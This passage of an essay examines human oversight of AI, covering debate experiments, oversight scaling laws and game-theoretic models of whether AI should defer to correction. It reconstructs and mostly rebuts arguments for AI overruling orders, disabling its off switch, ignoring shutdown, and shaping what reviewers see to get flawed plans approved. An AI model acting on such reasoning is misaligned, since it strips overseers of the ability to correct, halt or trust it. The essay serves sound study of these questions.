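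An employer could test whether heavy agent use erodes developers' skills by asking them to find planted faults without AI help, before and after six months of such use, and comparing them with colleagues who had used agents little. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, grouping related actions into one review, and keeping the approver separate from whoever benefits from the approval. The last two seem worth trying even if skills do not erode, because they address fatigue and conflicts of interest.

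### What people still contribute

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on tasks that its researchers gave to agents over the previous six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering. It also says that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems.

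OpenAI did not run the same tasks without help, so some might have succeeded anyway. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes. The company also had reasons to present both its progress and its control favorably, since the same article announced that it had built an automated "research intern".

OpenAI's researchers have less time to supervise each piece of agents' work than they used to. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's work.

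In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. Sessions by novices in the subject ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with intermediate or greater knowledge of it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value, so easier tasks probably do not explain the whole difference. But an AI model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and it treated correcting Claude as a sign of expertise, which could exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

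Neither company compared people working with agents against people or agents working alone, so these results do not show that the combination does better than either alone. They do suggest that people contribute a lot by saying what they want and redirecting the agent, which they may do well even if they rarely catch a dangerous command.

### Judging answers one could not have found

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that a judge who could not find an error alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

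*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the early experiments from 2023 and 2024, which used both human and AI judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Later studies tested this on more contested questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. Debate helped the sceptics less, though they probably needed correction more, but it did reduce their overconfidence.

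*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes an online experiment that compared people's accuracy after five procedures: consultancy, two forms of debate, and two forms of group deliberation. In one form of group deliberation, each person deliberated with two AI models that argued for different statements. The main result, given in the title, is that debate helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models. Experiments that use AI models as judges may therefore be a poor guide to how well people would do.

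A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a worse adviser than an agent that usually tries to get the answer right, so outperforming the consultant is a fairly easy test for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that users normally review one model's answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the requirement to defend wrong answers and, as its title indicates, still finds that debate helps. However, it studies labels for training AI models more than help for human reviewers.

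*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that a person reviewing a single model's answer decide whether to accept it based only on whether it passes checks, however persuasive the model is. The protection depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

Suppose these rates are 30% and 10%, and one failed check is enough to reject a claim. A false claim then survives one round at most 40% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But the person's mistakes could make a true claim fail at least one of the five checks up to 41% of the time. If people make more mistakes as they tire, later rounds give less protection than this calculation assumes.

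Other methods split a difficult judgment into easier parts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that some of these parts will still be judgment calls on which experts disagree, such as how much weight to give an experiment as evidence. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that is true of AI safety research.

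### When the ability gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often a weaker AI system succeeds in overseeing a stronger one. It rates systems on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 higher is expected to win about ten of every eleven points. The study covers four games and includes nested oversight, in which a weak system oversees a stronger one that oversees one stronger still.

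| Game | Oversight success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The success rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. Even in the debate game, the overseer succeeded only a little more than half the time. That was still about five times its success rate in the war game at the same gap in strength, so the kind of check matters a great deal.

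In the study's model, extra general ability stops helping beyond a certain point in each task. If a task is simple enough that both the overseer and the system it oversees have reached that point, making the system more capable gives it no further advantage. Confirming that a file still exists is such a task, but judging whether a research programme is sound probably isn't.

The overseers in these games were AI models, so the percentages do not predict how well people would do. People get tired, as Anthropic's testers may have, but they may also have evidence that the system lacks. Experiments with human judges rarely vary the ability gap systematically, so there is no comparable curve for people.

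## Does failed review of narrow algorithms predict failed correction of superhuman AI?

In games between AI models, weaker overseers succeeded less often as the systems they checked grew stronger. It is tempting to extend that trend to superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the people overseeing it across the tasks they would have to judge. If judges and clerks already struggle with simple risk scores, they may have no use for a correction right over such a system. A correction right is a standing power of people to overrule, stop, alter or retrain an AI system, which the system does not resist. The argument against it runs as follows:

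1. Reviewers of narrow algorithms cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.
2. The difficulty grows as the system's ability exceeds the reviewer's.
3. A correction right is worth only what its holder's judgment is worth.
4. Correction rights over superhuman AI are therefore worthless, or even harmful.

### Who has argued this

The numbered version is a reconstruction, and the closest published arguments defend only parts of it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes nearest to the "harmful" conclusion. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, published in Daily Philosophy, he imagines a passenger giving orders to a self-driving car. A car that obeyed to the letter might stop in the middle of a busy road, while a much wiser car might take the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. He concludes that because people are fallible, keeping them in control will produce unsafe actions.

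Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. If so, people may be unable to obtain a right to correct it, but that right could still be very valuable to anyone who had it. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, an online article that makes a similar point, warns that both controlled and uncontrolled AI can be dangerous, which is not an argument for giving up the power to intervene.

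Philosophers have discussed ideas related to the third premise. According to EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a stricter view, "AI Preemptionism", on which people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a reliably better AI. The argument for it is that if an adviser has a better track record than you, mixing your own opinion into its answer will tend to make the answer worse. Lange rejects this view for reasons that bear on the third premise.

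Both views are about what to believe. An AI could predict a policy's results better than any person and still have a goal that people would reject, so accurate beliefs alone are not enough to decide who should have the power to stop it.

### How much the record on narrow algorithms shows

The first premise is false if taken literally. Skitka's students caught nearly half of their flight aid's failures, and Allegheny County's hotline workers were about twice as likely to investigate a family with a middling score when that score was wrongly low. The evidence is much better for a weaker premise, that people who check every output of an accurate algorithm often overrule too many correct ones to improve on it.

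Some of the worst results also reflect working conditions rather than ability. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, which doesn't show what they could have found in ten minutes. A government could assign a few specialists to oversee a superhuman system, with months to work and no quota. But it might not pay for them, judging by the evidence from insurers and public agencies.

The successes may not carry over to superhuman AI. Hotline workers did well partly because they had heard the call, which the algorithm's score did not take into account. A superhuman AI might have a transcript of every call and compare it with thousands of others. Attention would also remain a problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is hard to monitor agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with one another.

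Fading skills would also be a problem, and Gaube and colleagues call for investment in maintaining the expertise that oversight needs. Tsai and Ku (2024), in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it*, similarly recommend "epistemic heed", which means paying attention to a superintelligence's output while reasoning for oneself as much as possible. That might preserve some skill, but it could not make people as good as the system.

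The evidence gives some reason to expect that people would be poor at approving a superhuman system's outputs one by one. That reason is limited because the evidence includes no case of people reviewing a system that outperformed them at everything they had to judge.

### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

The second premise assumes that someone must be roughly as able as the system to judge its work, which is false for some problems. Suppose an AI reports that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97. Finding those factors by trial could take up to 24 divisions by primes, but checking them takes one multiplication. For a number hundreds of digits long, the search could be too much for every computer in the world, while the check would still be easy. Being far more capable would not help a system get a wrong answer past such a check.

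Most decisions that matter are harder to check than this. Neth (2025) borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would also permanently turn the sky orange. A checker can confirm that the plan lowers the temperature, but before approving it they must also know that it has no unacceptable side effects. No single calculation covers every possible side effect, and the checker may not think to ask about the colour of the sky.

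AI might help the checker work out what to ask. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving the people in charge advanced forecasting tools, so that they understand the long-term implications of an AI's decisions before they consent. If a forecast mentioned an orange sky, a checker who would never have thought to ask about it could easily say whether they wanted it. This helps only if the forecasting tool doesn't share the planner's mistakes. If both systems learned from the same data and neither represents the colour of the sky, the forecast will repeat the planner's error.

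A more serious difficulty is that a capable system might influence what its checkers see. The software that scored families in Allegheny County could not choose which records the workers read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) summarises two studies of systems that can influence what people see. Lang and colleagues (2024) showed that when people see only part of what an AI does, training it on their ratings can lead it to produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws. Emmons and colleagues (2024) found in a theoretical model that an AI can have an incentive to interfere with what people observe, even when its goal is to help them.

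A reviewer's detection rate on a narrow algorithm's errors could be far too optimistic for a system that selects what it presents, because nobody chose the narrow algorithm's errors for their persuasiveness. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed plans, and the system can prepare ten write-ups of each flawed plan, predict which ones the reviewer would accept, and submit one of those. If the reviewer's reactions to the ten are independent, the reviewer would reject all of them only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. A reviewer who catches 30% would almost never stop a flawed plan. These figures exaggerate the loss, because real write-ups of one plan would share some visible flaws and no system predicts people perfectly.

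| | Narrow algorithm | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer sees | Mostly files and people outside the algorithm's control | Possibly material the system wrote or selected |
| What the reviewer knows that the system does not | Often a good deal, such as what a caller said | Perhaps little beyond their own wishes |
| Causes of error | Missing data, a bad rule, changed conditions | The same, and possibly a wrong goal pursued competently |
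| Response to the prospect of correction | None | The system may be able to avoid it |
| Help with checking | Usually a score and an explanation | Forecasts, or work broken into steps that people can check |

The last row favours superhuman AI, but the others mostly count against it. The second premise therefore holds for open-ended plans that people can judge only through the system's own account, and fails where they can easily make an independent check.

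### The Off-Switch Game

The third premise, that a right of correction is only as good as its holder's judgment, has a precise counterpart in a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee in Russell's example, usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it cannot achieve the goal once someone has turned it off.

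The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first and has three options:

- it can act at once, bypassing the human, and the action turns out to have some value U, positive or negative;
- it can switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- it can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

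If the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting can then never do worse than the other options, because the robot gets the benefit of every good action and avoids every bad one. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good. Its incentive to wait, written Δ, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's estimates of U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting and the second is the value of the better of the robot's other two options.

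People make mistakes, and a worked example shows what they do to Δ. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the robot waits, and the person makes the wrong choice at a rate q whether the action is good or bad, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.1 × q × 10 = 9 − 10q.

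Deferring to the person is therefore better than acting only if q is below 0.1. At even odds, acting is worth 0 and deferring is worth 5 − 10q, so deferring is better until q reaches 0.5, when the person's judgment is no better than a coin toss.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 − 10q | 50% |
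| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10q | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10q | 1% |

When the two outcomes are equally large, the robot should defer only if the person errs less often than the robot would. This is the break-even condition for human review, derived here from the robot's choice. It seems to confirm the third premise, since a superhuman AI would by definition err less often than its overseers.

The premise holds less well when mistakes differ in size. If the bad outcome is −50 instead of −10, acting is worth 4 and deferring is worth 9 − 14q, so deferring is better until q reaches about 36%. A person who is wrong a third of the time is still worth consulting before an action that could go very badly, even though the robot is right nine times out of ten.

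*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a contrary example, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to +90, so he is 90% sure she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always accurate. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better not to ask. An answer can mislead without being a lie, if Rob mishears her or she is mistaken about what she wants. The threshold is so low because a wrong booking does little harm on average, while wrongly refusing one loses much more value.

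Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent human error differently, with a formula in which people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, the person makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the action is worth plus or minus 10, and about once in 22,000 times when it is worth plus or minus 50. Under this model, human oversight of grave decisions would be very reliable. But Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, perhaps because they had nothing of their own at risk.

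The model also covers the opposite failing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the child could not recognise a fault in its driving. Someone who thinks people will be like toddlers beside a superhuman AI could cite this example to support the argument. But the example works because the designers and parents have already settled where the car should go, and someone other than the child can still stop it.

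### When neither side knows everything

In the original game, the human knows the value of the action. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption, since a powerful AI may know many things that its user does not. In their example, Alice wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion program is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

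| | Old program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, Alice's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, the average payoff is 1.75. Old programs help on average and do little damage when they fail, so here even a perfectly rational human is better off with an AI that sometimes bypasses her.

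Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer, so in their model her approval helps only if she has information the AI lacks. They show that giving her more information can make the AI defer less. If the AI can communicate everything it has observed, however, she can safely make all the decisions. That is feasible with a deletion program, but much less feasible when the AI has a vast number of relevant observations.

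These results strongly support a narrow version of the third premise. If an AI shares people's goals, estimates its own reliability correctly and knows nearly everything they know, then requiring them to approve each action will usually make things worse.

### Should robots be obedient?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Milli and three of the same researchers, models a robot that can learn from the orders it gets over many decisions. At each step, a person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot may obey or do something else. The person knows what she values but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. A robot that always obeys can do no better than her orders, but one that uses them to estimate her preferences, and then acts on its estimate, can correct her mistakes.

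They prove that the best such robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. The less rational she is, the larger this advantage is in the long run, although the robot learns more slowly because her orders are less informative. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right. The performance lost by always obeying therefore grows with the robot's ability. So far this looks like a proof of the argument against correction rights.

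The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people can care about. Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which this model was wrong. In their standard set-up, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always followed orders. A robot that was missing some features obeyed too little and could do worse than the one that always followed orders. For example, a system with no variable for the colour of the sky will treat a person's objection to an orange sky as a mistake.

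Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period and check whether its model would have led it to follow a person's first order in each case. If it often would not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In a simulation with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary learning robot when the model was missing features, and just as well when it was not. They conclude that in the long run robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but for now designers should make them "err on the side of obedience".

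Refusing an order is different from resisting correction. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that does not move when its blind owner says "go", because moving would be unsafe. The paper argues that machines should refuse some orders, but that a chain of command should let the user override the objection. A machine designed this way can correct a person's mistake while leaving the final decision to that person.

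### If the AI's confidence or goals are wrong

All of these calculations use the AI's own estimate of how good its action is, but people want correction rights mainly in case that estimate is wrong.

Suppose an AI puts the chance that its actions are good at 99%, but only 60% of them are. The outcomes are +10 and −10, as before, and the person it could consult errs 20% of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 7.9, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4, so the AI's overconfidence leads it to choose the option with half the value.

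The losses are larger when the AI has the wrong goals. Suppose a programming error reverses its goal, so that it seeks out actions people would hate, and 90% of its proposals are bad. Letting it act is worth −8 per proposal. Review by the person who errs 20% of the time raises this to −1, because she stops most of the bad actions but lets some through. Her mediocre judgment is therefore worth 7 per proposal. Switching the AI off is worth 0, so she can avoid the remaining loss if she recognises that the system as a whole should stop.

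*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines whether a system with such an error would let people stop it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the Off-Switch Game, an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to learn. In Carey's example, an AI chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10% chance that the AI's code contains a plus sign where there should be a minus, so that it scores the −50 outcome as +54.

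A faulty AI takes the risky option whatever the human says. In half of those cases the result is −50, so the average loss from the fault is 2.5, which is more than people can gain from the AI when it works. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI ignores it, as it ignored the first instruction, because by its own scores the risky option is better whatever the human prefers. Nothing it hears can change its choice, even though uncertainty about human preferences was supposed to make it listen.

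Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the AI to shut down on command. The human can now order the safe option and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if the AI can reach the same result by a route on which the command doesn't work, the expected loss returns. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even the healthy AI shut itself down, which leaves people with nothing. Offering exactly what the AI would otherwise have received works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly.

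He also finds a gap in the safeguard of Milli and colleagues. Suppose the AI's software records two actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. The AI predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, then repeatedly performs the worse action afterwards. If the better action was shutting down, the AI passes the trial and then ignores every instruction to stop.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about an AI's readiness to overrule people based on its own estimates. Milli and colleagues suggest this is a feature, while Carey argues it is a bug. The answer depends on whether the estimates are right, and asking the AI can't settle that, because a faulty AI would give the same confident answer as a sound one. Neth makes a similar objection to the Off-Switch Game, which was attractive because designers would not need to specify human preferences correctly.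 Once people can send misleading signals, the AI's deference depends on its initial assumptions about those preferences, which may be just as hard to specify.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the opposite hope, that better training will align AI with human wishes so well that oversight becomes unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. If someone did demonstrate them, the third premise would have real force, and correction rights would matter much less. But demonstrating them would require evidence about the AI's goals that doesn't come from the AI, and people would need some power to act if that evidence was unfavorable.

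### Approving each action and halting the system

Despite its name, the Off-Switch Game models case-by-case approval. In the game, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it, the robot can let the human decide whether a given action goes ahead. A board with the power to halt an AI system has a different task, since it can look at many actions before making one decision.

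Because of this difference, a reviewer can be useful even when the game implies they should be ignored. Suppose a healthy AI takes good actions 90% of the time, a faulty one does so only 10% of the time, and reviewers misjudge 30% of individual actions. Requiring reviewers to approve every action of the healthy AI would do harm, reducing the value per action from 8 to 6. Now suppose that reviewers don't approve individual actions, but instead assess 100 past actions and halt the system if fewer than 50 look good to them. On average, 66 of the healthy AI's actions would look good to them, compared with 34 of the faulty one's. The chance of halting a healthy system is below one in 1,000, as is the chance of missing a faulty one.

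So the third premise is ambiguous. A correction right is worth what its holder's judgment is worth on the question the right puts to them. "Is this action a mistake?" may be far beyond the overseers of a superhuman AI, while "Is this system doing what we built it for?" may not be. Lange's own proposal fits this reading. He would have people defer to a reliable AI by default, but withhold deference in four circumstances:

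- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the AI;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has relevant information that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Only the last of these requires special knowledge of the case. People can establish the others from test records, error counts and a second system, without being able to do the AI's work themselves. Someone must also have compared the AI's answers with the truth to build the track record that justifies deference.

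The calculation with 100 actions generously assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, that the AI behaves as well when no one is assessing it, and that the AI doesn't control the evidence reviewers use. If the same persuasive style fools them every time, reviewing more cases will not help. Reviewers would also need outcomes they can observe for themselves, such as money that has left an account or a patient who has recovered.

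The third assumption is that the harm done in the meantime is tolerable. A faulty system would have taken about 90 bad actions before anyone stopped it, and one of them might have been irreversible. Neth stresses that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the AI can change the world permanently. Approval in advance is therefore still valuable for the few irreversible actions, even if the approver is much less able than the system. In the worked example, a possible loss of 50 was enough to justify consulting someone who is wrong a third of the time.

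A halt also needs something safe to fall back on. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an automatic kill switch responds only to triggers that someone has anticipated and specified, and that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state. After an agent has sent money or published a secret, there may be no such state. Stopping a superhuman AI that runs a power grid could do more harm than leaving its fault in place for another week. The value of a halt therefore depends partly on preparations made years earlier, such as keeping other ways of running the grid.

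Retraining an AI asks more of people than halting it, because they have to know what is wrong or at least be able to recognise an improvement. Training on people's approvals is risky if those people were tired or misled, so Mitchell and colleagues propose auditing the approvals first. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an online essay, questions the popular hope that an AI that accepts correction reasonably well will help its designers find and fix its remaining flaws, so that small errors shrink with each round of correction. If the first version has a small error that conceals itself, each round could preserve it.

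A more optimistic essay, *Corrigibility Scales to Value Alignment*, suggests that an AI could learn to predict what the people in charge would correct in cases they understand, and extend those predictions to cases too complex for them. But nobody could directly check the predictions in the complex cases, where people would depend on them most.

### Harmful corrections and systems that resist

A right to halt can also do harm if it is misused. For example, an attacker could use it to make the power grid fail. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* mentions contradictory and malevolent orders, and skilled reviewers are no protection against malice. The power to retrain a system is more dangerous than the power to halt it, because retraining may let someone turn the system to any purpose, including attacking people. Requiring several independent people to approve retraining, but fewer to approve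 a halt, would reflect that difference.

Overseers who judge well may still not use their power to intervene. The AI companies halted their own systems within days or weeks of noticing a fault, while the Australian government took years to stop Robodebt, a far simpler system. The difference in speed had little to do with how far each system's ability exceeded its overseers'.

These arguments about the value of a correction right don't show that people could have one. A narrow algorithm never interferes with its own withdrawal. For more capable systems, Thornley's *The shutdown problem* describes the engineering task as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Carey's examples show that these three requirements are in tension.

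Uncertainty about human preferences leads an AI to accept correction only under demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a preference-learning AI shuts down when it should if, among other things, it knows what the human has observed and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a warning from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that if the AI can get the same information about human preferences from other sources, it may do better by disabling its off switch and learning what it needs before deciding. A superhuman AI would presumably have many such sources.

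Other researchers therefore try to make acceptance of shutdown independent of the AI's estimates. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that can override everything else and that the AI has no incentive to remove. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that an agent that maximises a single stream of reward cannot meet all the usual criteria for accepting correction in every setting. It proposes separate goals in a strict order, with the safety goals as hard limits that must be met before the task counts. Under that design the AI would not weigh the overseer's competence against its own before letting itself be stopped, so its deference would no longer depend on q.

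The design moves the difficulty to the safety goals, which engineers must specify and train correctly. A mistake there could reproduce Carey's faulty sign in the one part of the system that people rely on to contain mistakes elsewhere. Carey accepts that some part has to work for any button to work. He argues for a small module because people have a much better chance of checking a few hundred lines of code than an entire superhuman AI. This is therefore another check that may be far easier than the work it guards.
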